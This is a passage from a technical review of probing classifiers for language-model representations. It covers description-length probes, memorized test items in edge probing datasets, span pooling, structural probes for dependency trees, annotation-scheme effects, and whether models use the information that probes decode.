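| Named entities | 92.3 | 95.0 | 93.5 | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 91.9 | 84.4 | 381 | 212 | 365 |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 92.9 | 90.7 | 60 | 51 | 65 |
| Relations | 55.8 | 75.2 | 69.1 | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

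The random encoder needs a longer code than the trained one on every task. In part-of-speech tagging, its code is about 1.5 times as long, and its probe makes almost twice as many errors (4.3% against 2.2%). Voita and Titov use this task as an example of a large difference that accuracy hides, but the accuracies (95.7% and 97.8%) look close mainly because both are near 100%. The error rates also differ by at least as large a factor as the code lengths on dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The code lengths differ by a larger factor only on constituents and relations.

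Voita and Titov also conclude that untrained context brings less than half the benefit of trained context. This is true of the compression ratio, which divides the length of a code without any probe by the length of the actual code. But in bits saved relative to layer 0, the random encoder achieves 62% of the trained one's benefit on parts of speech and 68% on dependencies, compared with 12% on constituents and 9% on semantic roles. Pretraining is therefore responsible for nearly all of the improvement on constituents and semantic roles. On parts of speech and dependencies, much of the improvement comes from mixing neighboring words together in almost any way and letting the probe learn the rest. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) instead attributes the similar scores of random and pretrained encoders largely to biases in the test data.

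On coreference, the random encoder scores 0.8 points higher than layer 0, but its code is longer, at 65 kilobits compared with 60. The extra examples the probe needed outweighed its gain in accuracy, so the higher score alone is not good evidence that random mixing helps.

The online code is also imperfect because learning speed depends on more than the information in a vector. Kunz and Kuhlmann doubled the length of ELMo's word embeddings by appending a copy of each one to itself. This added no information, but the probes learned faster and outperformed those on the first contextual layer until they had about 2,048 examples. A change like this would also shorten the online code. Comparing the trained and random ELMo is safe because their vectors have the same length, but comparing BERT-base with BERT-large may not be.

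A short code also does not rule out the context-only hypothesis. If an encoder records the neighboring words in a convenient form, a probe can quickly learn grammatical labels from them. Description length measures how much easier the encoder makes the labels to learn, whether it encodes grammatical structure or only the neighboring words.

### Which checks researchers use now

Control tasks and simple probes are now part of the standard advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, recommends reporting a control-task baseline, using the least expressive probe that suffices, and checking that results hold across random seeds and data splits. It also recommends comparing the results with probes trained on random representations, and suggests considering description length. It recommends further validation when only an MLP can extract a property,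 which is the opposite of Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the most accurate probe available.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), from the same month, shows the advice in practice on a question unrelated to grammar. Mehrafarin and Konstas studied vectors that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B produce while reasoning step by step. They trained probes to predict whether copying a vector into a run without written reasoning would lead to the right answer. They chose linear probes, citing Hewitt and Liang for the view that these are too simple to learn the task themselves, and reported control tasks in an appendix. They also kept all the vectors from one chain of reasoning on the same side of the train-test split, because such vectors are strongly correlated.

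Hewitt and Liang's control tasks matter more than the choice of a linear probe. Their linear probe learned random tags with 71.2% accuracy from vectors of about a thousand numbers, and Llama 3.1 8B's vectors have 4,096.

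## How much of the score comes from memorized test items?

Control tasks show that a probe can memorize a label for each word. This inflates an ordinary edge probing score more when more of the test items also occur in the training data. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023), Sagnik Ray Choudhury and Jushaan Kalra counted these repeated items in 17 edge probing datasets and found many in most of them. They argue that repetition largely explains why random encoders sometimes score nearly as well as pretrained ones. Their results support this for part-of-speech tagging, but much less for semantic roles, constituents and relations.

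### Three ways to answer without the sentence

The 17 datasets are the ten from the original experiments and seven others, most of them from the work of Liu and colleagues. Ray Choudhury and Kalra define three heuristics, none of which uses the rest of the sentence:

- Exact memory answers a test item if it occurs in the training data with only one label. If "Google" is always an organization in training, the heuristic labels it an organization in the test.
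- Label frequency also covers items with several labels in training, and predicts from how often each label occurred.
- Uniform guessing, the baseline, ignores those frequencies and treats the labels as equally likely.

For OntoNotes parts of speech, 98.1% of the test items can be answered by exact memory, 65.4% by label frequency and 35.3% by uniform guessing. For SemEval relations, the figures are 3.4%, 0.1% and 3.3%. The part-of-speech figures total almost 200% because some items can be answered by more than one heuristic, so the shares can't be added.

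The 98.1% is hard to reconcile with the condition that an item has only one label, because common words such as "that" have several tags in a corpus of two million tokens. On the Penn Treebank, a probe could supposedly answer 97.1% of the items from exact memory, but when Zhang and Bowman gave each word in that corpus its most common tag, only 89.9% of the tags were correct. The exact-memory figure probably counts every item that occurs in training with the correct label at least once, even if it also occurs with others. If so, it is an upper limit, and a probe that relied on memory would score lower.

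In tasks with two spans, the count can also understate what a probe gains from familiar words, because an item counts as repeated only if the whole pair recurs. Only 5.2% of the test items in the proto-role dataset SPR1 are repeats, yet ELMo's lexical baseline scores 80.1 on it. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which a probe on BERT had to decide whether one word names a broader category that includes another, as "bird" does for "robin". The probe's accuracy was above 90% when the broader word was new but the other had appeared in training, and below 60%, close to chance, when both were new. None of the pairs had appeared in training, so removing exact repeats would not have exposed the gain from familiar words.

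### Scores on the remaining items

Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained probes on BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and randomly initialized copies of both, using the full training data. They then removed the test items solvable by a heuristic and measured how far accuracy fell. A probe that had relied on the heuristic should do much worse on the remaining items.

Removing the exact-memory items lowered the random encoders' accuracy by a larger percentage than the pretrained encoders' on 11 of the 17 datasets. On eight of those, the random encoders' drop was more than twice as large. The table gives the accuracies for BERT on the remaining items.

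| Task | Items removed | Linear, pretrained | Linear, random | MLP, pretrained | MLP, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (OntoNotes) | 98.1% | 81.6 | 17.4 | 83.0 | 28.0 |
| Named entities (OntoNotes) | 70.5% | 88.0 | 35.8 | 84.6 | 38.5 |
| Dependency labels (English Web Treebank) | 38.0% | 69.4 | 32.6 | 80.6 | 42.4 |
| Constituents | 45.0% | 62.2 | 38.2 | 70.6 | 49.0 |
| Semantic roles | 32.1% | 67.8 | 44.5 | 80.3 | 51.1 |
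| Relations | 3.4% | 55.1 | 22.4 | 65.0 | 26.0 |
| Dependency prediction (Penn Treebank) | 68.0% | 64.5 | 63.1 | 86.7 | 80.1 |
| Coreference (Winograd-style) | 29.0% | 48.4 | 49.7 | 59.9 | 49.7 |

With the linear probe, there is almost no gap on the last two tasks. In dependency prediction, the probe has to decide whether there is a grammatical link between two words. The probe's design may explain the small gap, because Ray Choudhury and Kalra averaged the vectors of the two spans before passing them to the probe. If the spans have vectors u and v, a linear probe with weights w computes:

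w · (u + v)/2 = (w · u)/2 + (w · v)/2

In the linear probe, each word contributes to the score separately, so the probe can't test whether the two vectors fit together. An MLP partly can, and with the pretrained encoder it scores 22 points higher than the linear probe. The Winograd-style result is less clear. The MLP scores ten points higher with pretrained BERT than with random BERT, but only about one point higher with pretrained RoBERTa than with random RoBERTa. Fewer than 700 test items also remain after filtering.

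Uniform guessing among the labels seen with a pair in training is also a poor baseline. On dependency labels, removing the items answered this way lowered random BERT's linear score by 28.0%, almost as much as removing the exact-memory items (29.4%). Most repeated pairs probably have only one label in training, and for those pairs the guess is always right.

### Why coreference needed separate treatment

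On OntoNotes coreference, the linear probes' accuracy rose after filtering, by 2.9% for pretrained BERT and 7.4% for random BERT. Because almost four fifths of the test pairs do not corefer, Ray Choudhury and Kalra resampled the data so that both answers were equally common and a probe that always answered "no" would score 50%.

On the balanced data, pretrained BERT scored 70.5 with the linear probe, compared with 60.4 for random BERT. With the MLP, the scores were 85.9 and 73.1. Filtering now lowered the random encoder's scores more than the pretrained encoder's. For BERT, the extra drop was 19.3 percentage points with the MLP but only 3.5 with the linear probe.

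### Was the gap there before filtering?

The claim that repetition hid the difference between pretrained and random encoders requires their scores to have been similar on the full test sets. The original accuracies follow from the published figures:

original accuracy = filtered accuracy / (1 − percentage drop/100)

For part-of-speech tagging with the linear probe, filtering lowered pretrained BERT's accuracy by 15.45% to 81.62, so its original accuracy was about 96.5 (81.62/0.8455). Random BERT's was about 62.1. The next table gives pretrained BERT's lead over random BERT, in points, before and after filtering.

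| Task | Linear, before | Linear, after | MLP, before | MLP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 34.5 | 64.2 | 17.4 | 55.0 |
| Named entities | 42.2 | 52.1 | 29.6 | 46.0 |
| Dependency labels | 29.8 | 36.8 | 28.3 | 38.1 |
| Constituents | 25.5 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 21.6 |
| Semantic roles | 22.3 | 23.3 | 24.8 | 29.2 |
| Relations | 33.6 | 32.7 | 39.5 | 39.0 |

Pretrained BERT was far ahead on all six tasks before any filtering. Filtering widened the lead considerably for parts of speech, named entities and dependency labels. It changed the lead little for constituents and relations, so repetition can't have reduced the lead much on those tasks.

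The near-ties that prompted the study came from different random encoders. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's pretrained word vectors in their random version. Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomized the whole network, which makes their comparison with Voita and Titov's gaps misleading. But pretrained word vectors don't fully explain the near-ties, since Zhang and Bowman found one even with a completely random recurrent network. Words may be harder to identify from the top layer of a random 12-layer transformer than from a shallow recurrent network.

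### What else does filtering change?

Filtering removes the benefit of memory, but it also makes the test harder. In OntoNotes part-of-speech tagging, it leaves only about 4,100 of the 212,121 test items, probably rare words and common words used in unusual ways. Pretrained BERT's drop from 96.5 to 81.6 therefore can't be attributed to memory alone. Filtering probably also changes the mix of labels, since unfamiliar words are more often names than determiners, but Ray Choudhury and Kalra rebalanced only the coreference data.

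The filter also penalizes probes that rely on memory. Suppose "play" is always a noun in the training data. The filter removes test items where it is a noun and keeps those where it is a verb. A probe that relies on memory gets all the remaining "play" items wrong, so it scores lower on the filtered test than it would on a fresh sample of words.

Pretraining can also help with unfamiliar words even without context, because layer 0 of a pretrained encoder gives similar words similar vectors, while layer 0 of a random encoder does not. Part of the 64-point gap may therefore come from word vectors rather than grammatical information about the sentence. Running the lexical baseline on the filtered items would show how much, but the study compares only pretrained and random encoders.

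Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, sorted test items by whether they had occurred in the probe's training data. They ignored the labels, so they did not select for items that memorization would get wrong. They trained linear probes on frozen encoders, using automatically annotated arguments about topics such as gun control. Averaged over five encoders, including BERT and RoBERTa, F1 on unseen items was 15.8 points below the overall score for parts of speech, 6.0 for named entities and 1.9 for dependencies. Unseen words may still be harder for other reasons, but the larger gap for parts of speech suggests that familiar words matter most for that task. The small gap for dependencies is weaker evidence against memorization, because an unseen pair often contains a familiar word.

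Probes also scored lower on new topics. The average loss was only 0.5 points for parts of speech and 1.2 for dependencies, but 4.5 for named entities. Entity scores also dropped with larger encoders. With Pythia 12B, the score fell from 57.3 to 50.5 when the test topics were new.

### Does filtering make description length unnecessary?

Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that simple probes can distinguish pretrained from random encoders on cleaned data, so description-length probes may not be necessary. They support this with a standard approximation for the length of a code:

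code length ≈ −log₂ P(labels | best-fitting probe) + (p/2) log₂ n

Here p is the number of parameters in the probe and n is the number of examples. Both are the same for a pretrained and a random encoder, so the second term, the penalty for the probe's size, cancels when the two are compared. The first term measures only how well the probe fits the labels, which an ordinary probe also shows.

The approximation doesn't work well here. For a linear probe that maps 768 numbers to 48 tags, with 36,912 parameters and OntoNotes' 2,070,382 training examples, the second term alone comes to about 387 kilobits. Voita and Titov needed 192 kilobits to transmit the same part-of-speech labels with trained ELMo, including the bits needed to learn a larger probe. The number of bits needed for the probe also depends on how regular the relation between vectors and labels is, so it need not cancel. Voita and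 Titov showed this dependence with random labels, which required larger probes.

Even without filtering, a simple probe is enough to show that pretrained BERT differs from random BERT, but it may not be enough for closer comparisons, such as between two layers of a trained encoder. Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit their argument to large datasets and say it is not a general criticism of description length.

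Their probes also differ from those of Tenney and colleagues in ways that affect the scores. They used only the encoder's top layer and a plain average of the vectors in each span, whereas the original probe learns weights for both layers and tokens. Averaging the two spans also removes the distinction between predicate and argument. They trained for three passes through the data and reported accuracy instead of F1, except for proto-roles. Subtracting their drops from the original edge probing scores therefore wouldn't correct for memorization.

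### Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

Filtering changes only the test set. *Test Harder than You Train* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2021) also changes the training data. It uses extrapolation splits, which train a probe on easy examples and test it on hard ones. A control probe is trained on examples of all kinds and tested on the same hard examples. If both probes do badly, the test examples are difficult, but if only the first does, it has failed to generalize from the easy examples.

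Researchers trained a small MLP on each layer of BERT-base and defined difficulty in several ways. For part-of-speech tagging, an item was easy if the word had its most common tag and hard otherwise. A probe that memorizes each word's most common tag will label every easy item correctly and every hard item incorrectly. Across the layers, accuracy on hard items was 23–42 points below the ordinary test score, compared with 11–35 points for the control probe. It was very low in the first layers and much higher in later ones, which suggests that probes on the early layers depend more on recognizing the word.

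For dependency labels, difficulty was the distance between the two words. A probe trained only on pairs of adjacent words never exceeded 46% accuracy on pairs more than four positions apart. Adding pairs two positions apart to the training data raised the maximum to 62%, but the control probe reached 85% on the same test items.

Kunz and Kuhlmann saw no evidence in this result that the probe extracts useful linguistic knowledge. However, the control probe reached 85%, so the vectors of distant words do contain usable information about their relation. The failure shows that a rule learned from nearby words doesn't carry over well to distant ones. Some grammatical relations are also rare between neighbors, so the probe may have had few examples of their labels. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that a negative result doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the probe may have used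 other features that happened to work on the easy examples.

The results depend heavily on how difficulty is defined. Long sentences contain many easy words, and part-of-speech probes trained on sentences of fewer than 17 words and tested on sentences of more than 29 were mostly only one or two points less accurate than the control probe.

### Test splits in later studies

Constructed sentences give researchers closer control over what makes a sentence hard. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes for BERT-large, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on web text, then tested them on sentences such as "The cat quickly and silently walks". A distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictability of the words made little difference, which is some evidence that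 the probes did not depend on familiar word combinations.

Other recent studies keep related items together when they split the data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for how many times a letter occurs in a word, tests the probe only on words absent from its training data. Such a split can still leave near-duplicates if it treats different forms of a word as unrelated. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that a random split of a model's vocabulary can put "dog" in the training set and "Dog" in the test set, and repeats its analysis with all forms of a word on the same side of the split.

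Separating words doesn't remove shortcuts that run through a whole dataset. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) examines probes that predict how well a language learner writes. Exams often assign different topics to different levels, so a probe can learn to recognize the topic instead of the learner's ability. The study tests for this by leaving a whole corpus out of training, and the probes do not generalize to it.

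## What does a probe on span vectors miss?

Memorized test items can make an edge probing score too high. The probe's design can also make the score too low, because an encoder may hold information in a layer, a token or a form that the probe can't use. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge in their study of BERT's layers that a probe's failure to find a linguistic pattern doesn't guarantee that the pattern is absent. A high score also shows less than the task's name suggests. The dependency probe, for example, receives every word with its correct head, so even a perfect score would not show that the vectors contain the tree.

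### What the top layer leaves out

Tenney and colleagues tested GPT and the two BERT models with both "cat", which uses only the top layer and the embeddings, and "mix", which uses all the layers. The table gives the F1 scores for BERT.

| Task | BERT-base, cat | BERT-base, mix | BERT-large, cat | BERT-large, mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.0 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | 83.7 | 86.7 | 80.1 | 87.0 |
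| Dependencies | 93.0 | 95.1 | 91.5 | 95.4 |
| Named entities | 96.1 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | 89.4 | 91.3 | 88.2 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | 88.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 91.4 |
| Proto-roles, SPR1 | 84.7 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 |
| Proto-roles, SPR2 | 83.0 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Coreference, Winograd-style | 53.6 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 61.4 |
| Relations | 78.3 | 82.0 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| Average | 84.8 | 86.3 | 84.2 | 87.3 |

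On constituents, BERT-large scores 80.1 with cat and 87.0 with mix. Its lexical baseline is 69.0, so the cat probe misses 6.9 of the 18.0 points that mix gains from context, or 38%. Probe size can't explain the gap, because the mixed vector is half as long as the concatenated one, so its probe has fewer parameters. Tenney and colleagues conclude that the most relevant information is in the intermediate layers. They also cite an earlier finding that the top layers may specialise too much in predicting words.

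The choice between cat and mix can reverse a comparison between encoders. BERT-large averages 0.6 points less than BERT-base with cat and 1.0 point more with mix. On constituents, BERT-large scores 4.5 points below ELMo with cat and 2.4 points above it with mix.

The results on the Winograd-style sentences suggest that the top layer lacks some information, but they can't settle the question. The cat probe scores less than a point above the lexical baseline, and the mix probe scores 7.6 points higher than the cat probe. Each score has an interval of ±6, so the difference between the two probes has an interval of about ±8.5, which includes zero.

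The original probe mixes layers using the same weights for both spans, so it misses differences in which layers are useful for each. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) gave the predicate and the argument separate weights in a semantic role probe, and the two sets turned out very different, so a single set has to be a compromise between them.

### How pooling hides information inside a span

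The probe also has to compress a phrase into one vector, which can lose information. *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations* (Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues, 2020) kept the edge probing setup but compared six ways of pooling. Three use every token in the span: a plain average, the original probe's learned weighted average, and max pooling, which takes the largest value in each dimension across the token vectors. The other three combine only the first and last tokens.

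Toshniwal and colleagues found that, across eight frozen encoders, the pooling method mattered more than the choice of encoder. On constituent labeling, averaging scored more than 10 points below the best method. The gap shrank to less than half a point when they fine-tuned the encoders, which lets an encoder move information to where the probe can reach it. Testing only averaging on the frozen encoders would have badly underestimated the information these encoders contain about phrases.

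Max pooling was the most reliable method, but no method was best on every task. Methods that use the ends of the span did well on constituents, perhaps because a phrase often starts with an informative word such as a preposition. Methods that use the whole span did better on coreference, where the most informative word can be in the middle.

A probe can also fail because its training goes badly. In one task, the learned weighted average did worse than the plain average, even though it started training with equal weights and could have matched the plain average by keeping them equal.

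### Information in other tokens and in attention weights

An edge probe misses whatever the encoder stores outside the spans, such as information about a pronoun that a left-to-right model computes only at later words. In BERT, some information could be stored in a special marker that separates stretches of text. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base goes to this marker. Clark and colleagues considered whether the marker gathers information about the whole text, but doubted it because the marker attends almost entirely to itself and other copies of itself, which gives it little chance to gather anything. Small changes in the attention to the marker also barely affect BERT's predictions. Their explanation is that an attention head attends to the marker when the head's usual function doesn't apply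 to the current word.

Attention weights are a more promising place to look. Clark and colleagues treated each of BERT-base's 144 attention heads as a classifier that needs no training. For each word, the head's output is the word with the highest attention weight. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for the fixed-distance method. A third found a correct earlier mention for 65% of coreferring expressions, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word.

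No single attention head captures the whole dependency tree. The best one found the right head word 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion for BERT and RoBERTa in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* But a small probe that combined all 144 heads, using GloVe vectors to weight them, reached 77%. A network given GloVe vectors and the distance between the words reached 58%, and the same attention probe reached 30% on a BERT with random weights above the embeddings.

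This information can't be entirely absent from the token vectors, because each layer computes its attention weights from the vectors below it. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of two tokens and K and Q are learned tables of weights, the score behind the attention weight is:

score = (Khᵢ) · (Qhⱼ)

An attention head multiplies numbers from one token by numbers from the other. An edge probe instead joins the two span vectors end to end, so its MLP has to learn to approximate those products. That may be why Denning and colleagues learned more about who did what to whom from a single head than from a linear classifier on the sentence vectors, although those vectors also pooled many tokens.

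### Naming a link is easier than finding it

The five tokens of "I eat strawberry ice cream" form 15 possible spans, and a 20-token sentence has 210. The edge probe is given only the spans that annotators marked as phrases, so it is never tested on whether it can reject a span that isn't a phrase, such as "eat strawberry".

Toshniwal and colleagues added two tasks that test part of this missing step. In constituent detection, the probe distinguishes real phrases from random spans of the same length. In mention detection, it picks out referring expressions from among five times as many random spans. Methods that use the ends of a span did well on mention detection, but whole-span methods were better at deciding whether two given mentions corefer. So the best vectors for labeling a phrase are not always the best for finding it. Both tasks are still easier than parsing, because many random spans,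 such as "Disney is that", are obviously not phrases.

Scoring each edge separately also gives a higher number than scoring whole sentences would. BERT-large scores 95.4 on dependency labels. If we treat that as an accuracy and assume that errors are independent, the chance of labeling all 20 words of a sentence correctly is 0.954²⁰, or about 39%. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult sentences, so the true share is probably higher. Even a sentence with no errors would show only that the probe can label the links it is given. "Mary pushed John" has nine possible dependency trees, counting the choice of the top word, and the probe is given the links of the correct one.

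### A probe that has to build the tree

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested for the part that edge probing leaves out, and describe the two tests as complementary. Their probe has to recover which words are linked, without knowing any of the links in advance. It learns one table of weights, B, and computes a squared distance between each pair of words:

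d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training fits this distance to the number of links between the two words. For a sentence of n words, the loss is:

loss = (1/n²) Σ |links between i and j − d(i, j)²|

The sum covers all pairs of words, and training minimises the total over all sentences. In "Mary pushed John", each name is one link from the verb and two links from the other name. Suppose B maps "pushed" to (0, 0), "Mary" to (1, 0) and "John" to (0, 1). The squared distances are then 1, 1 and 2, which match the link counts exactly. The probe builds its tree by connecting all the words with the smallest possible total distance, which here links both names to the verb.

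The table gives the share of links that the probe recovered in *Wall Street Journal* sentences, ignoring their direction.

| Source of the tree | Links recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 |
| Random recurrent layer on top of ELMo's layer 0 | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

BERT-large's lead of almost 23 points over the random encoder is good evidence that pretraining makes the tree easier to recover. Letting B produce more than 64 or 128 numbers brought no improvement, so the probe needs only a small part of the vector. A second probe, which matches a vector's squared length to the word's depth in the tree, identified the top word of the sentence about 90% of the time with BERT-large. Even so, a score of 82.5% still leaves roughly three wrong links in a 20-word sentence. It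 is also well below the 95.4 for labeling, although the two scores come from different text and annotation.

The structural probe can also produce false negatives. Hewitt and Manning call their hypothesis extremely strict because it requires all pairs of words to encode their distance in the tree, and they expect a deep network to parse better from the same vectors. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of such a restriction in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. They trained a probe built like an attention head to predict the whole tree. An English sentence held an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its tree, and the probe extracted 28.0 of them from layer 7 of multilingual BERT. When they required the probe's key and query matrices (K and Q) to be equal, which makes the comparison symmetric like a distance, the best result fell to 23 bits, a loss of about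 five bits due to the restriction alone. However, the attention weights in BERT's own heads did not closely resemble trees.

### Where the structural probe still fails

Besides the drop in accuracy when adverbs separate a subject from its verb, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes were less accurate on links deep in the tree. They tested the structural probe and a polar probe, which also predicts each link's direction and label, on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. At a depth of ten, neither probe did better than distances between the original, untransformed vectors.

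The polar probe made errors on sentences with just one prepositional phrase. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", it tended to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat", and its analyses were wrong more often than right. A tree has a fixed number of links, so the extra link displaces another, usually the one between "by" and "cat". The probe did worse when both nouns could agree with the verb than when only the subject could, which suggests that it uses agreement as well as closeness. Diego-Simón and colleagues found the problem somewhat milder in BERT, which has context from both sides of each word.

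An edge probe would not reveal this mistake. It would receive the pair "mouse" and "moves" and label the relation between them, so "cat" would never be a possible answer.

The experiments don't establish whether these failures come from the probe or the language model. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training sentences join adjacent words, which could bias the probe toward linking nearby words. The model might also encode the tree in a nonlinear form that a linear transformation distorts, or it might not encode the tree correctly at all. Despite these errors, the probes did far better than a baseline that links words by distance alone.

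### Results depend on the annotation scheme

A probe's predictions can be judged only against a chosen set of labels, and linguists label the same sentence in different ways. For possessives, one of the attention heads that Clark and colleagues examined picks out the "'s", whereas the treebank marks the word that "'s" attaches to. They counted the head's output as correct, but a strict comparison with the treebank would have counted this regular pattern as a series of errors.

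Kuznetsov and Gurevych tested the effect of the labeling scheme by probing multilingual BERT with three sets of semantic role labels for the same sentences. PropBank, the scheme in the original edge probing data, uses a few numbered roles that follow syntax closely. VerbNet groups verbs into classes and uses about 30 general roles, such as Agent and Recipient. FrameNet describes types of situation and gives each its own roles, such as Buyer and Seller. The linear probe took one subword vector from the predicate and one from the argument.

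| Scheme | Labels, English | Labels, German | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 10 | 96% | 71% |
| VerbNet | 23 | 29 | 94% | 73% |
| FrameNet | 189 | 300 | 92% | 59% |

The lower German scores probably reflect a much smaller dataset, with 5,500 arguments compared with 23,900 in English. The layer weights are more informative. For arguments, the probes for every scheme relied mostly on the same layers as a dependency probe. For predicates, the English PropBank probe also relied on those layers, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes used lower layers that encode which word it is. This makes sense because VerbNet and FrameNet roles depend on which class or situation the verb belongs to. So the layers where BERT appears to encode semantic roles depend partly on the use of PropBank to define those roles.

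German PropBank behaved like VerbNet and FrameNet, not like English PropBank. Its creators had converted it from FrameNet annotations, and its numbered roles are consistent within each type of situation. Kuznetsov and Gurevych think this makes the probe more likely to group verbs by meaning. The German and English datasets also differ in language and size, but the comparison shows that two datasets with the same name need not test the same thing.

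They also report that proto-role properties can be extracted from BERT, contrary to earlier results. They trained a separate linear regression for each of eleven properties to predict the annotators' ratings. The mean squared error ranged from 0.47 for whether the participant is sentient to 1.29 for whether it exists as a physical object, or typical errors of about 0.7 and 1.1 points on a five-point scale. Without a lexical baseline, it is unclear how much context contributes to these predictions. The results also don't contradict Tenney and colleagues, whose probes predicted proto-roles fairly well but gained little from context.

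Schemes for annotating syntax also differ. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) describes probing BERT and ELMo in 13 languages with two kinds of dependency tree, Universal Dependencies (UD) and SUD. In "Atmosphere is always fun", the head is "fun" in UD and "is" in SUD. The probes fitted UD better overall, but Basque fitted SUD better, and Finnish, Korean and Turkish showed no clear preference.

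UD's advantage over SUD correlated strongly with the difference in height between their trees. SUD trees are taller in languages with many function words, because words such as "is" and "in" sit between the content words in the tree. Since structural probes do worse on deep links, UD's apparent advantage may partly come from a weakness of the probe.

### How much of a vector does a feature explain?

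Even perfect probe accuracy is weak evidence of how prominent a feature is in the vectors. Suppose each noun's vector has two numbers. The first depends only on the topic of the text and has a variance of 99. The second is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones. Plurals and singulars are equally common, so its variance is 1. A linear probe can identify every plural from the second number, but that number accounts for only 1% of the total variance.

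Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measured this share by reversing the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe predicts the vectors from a list of features, using ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. The result is the unexplained variance:

unexplained variance = sum of squared errors / total sum of squares

They then remove one group of features, refit the regression and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. In the made-up example, it would rise from 0 to 0.01 without the singular–plural feature and from 0 to 0.99 without the topic.

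The contrast is clearest in wav2vec2, a speech encoder, after it was fine-tuned to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from its top layers much more accurately than always guessing the most common sound would. But phonetic features explained almost none of the variance in those layers, and nearly all of it was unexplained when the speaker's identity was left out.

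For BERT, the syntactic features included each word's part of speech, dependency label and depth in the tree. The lexical features were fastText vectors, which don't depend on the sentence. Removing the lexical features raised the unexplained variance more at every layer, but removing the syntactic ones raised it too. Syntax therefore explains some variance that word identity, at least as fastText represents it, does not. RoBERTa and ModernBERT, a more recent encoder, gave similar results.

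This doesn't establish that BERT's vectors are more lexical than syntactic. When Shen and colleagues cut the lexical features from 100 numbers to 25 in their wav2vec2 analysis, only about 57% of the features' contribution remained, so describing a feature in more detail makes it seem more important. The method also doesn't count the variance that both groups can explain toward either group, and fastText vectors alone predict a word's part of speech with 62.8% accuracy. The syntactic group also includes the word's position in the sentence, which BERT adds directly to its input, so part of that group's contribution may have nothing to do with grammar.

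A feature that accounts for little of the variance could also be important to the network, since later layers could amplify a small difference. Nor does a probe show whether the model uses the structure. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* that probing results for 32 models failed to predict how well those models did on targeted tests of English syntax.

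## Does the model use the structure that a probe finds?

A probe tests whether a classifier can recover a label from an encoder's vectors, not whether the encoder's later steps depend on that information. Tenney and colleagues write in their paper on BERT's layers that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used", and they recommend combining probes with studies of behaviour. Other researchers have since trained encoders on tasks that don't require the probed property, deleted properties from BERT's vectors, and compared probing scores with models' behaviour. Their results show that a high probing score alone doesn't establish that a model uses the property, but they also suggest that BERT uses some of the grammar that probes find.

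### How information can be decodable but idle

In the earlier example, one number in each noun's vector is 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars. If the network's next step multiplies that number by 0, a probe can still identify every plural, but the number has no effect on the output.

Information that a model does not use can be left over from an earlier step that needed it, or it can be a by-product of something else. For example, a network that distinguishes recipes from news reports carries some information about tense, because the two kinds of text favour different verb forms. A probe could use this to predict tense even if the network never distinguished past from present.

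Training can also draw a linear probe towards directions that the network doesn't use, as Emneby, Yocum and Allen show in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026). They studied probes that predict a number, such as a year of birth. If we describe the vectors by a set of uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each direction is:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe's largest weight is on a direction in which the vectors barely vary. If λ/n is 0.01, the weights become about 0.50 and 0.10.

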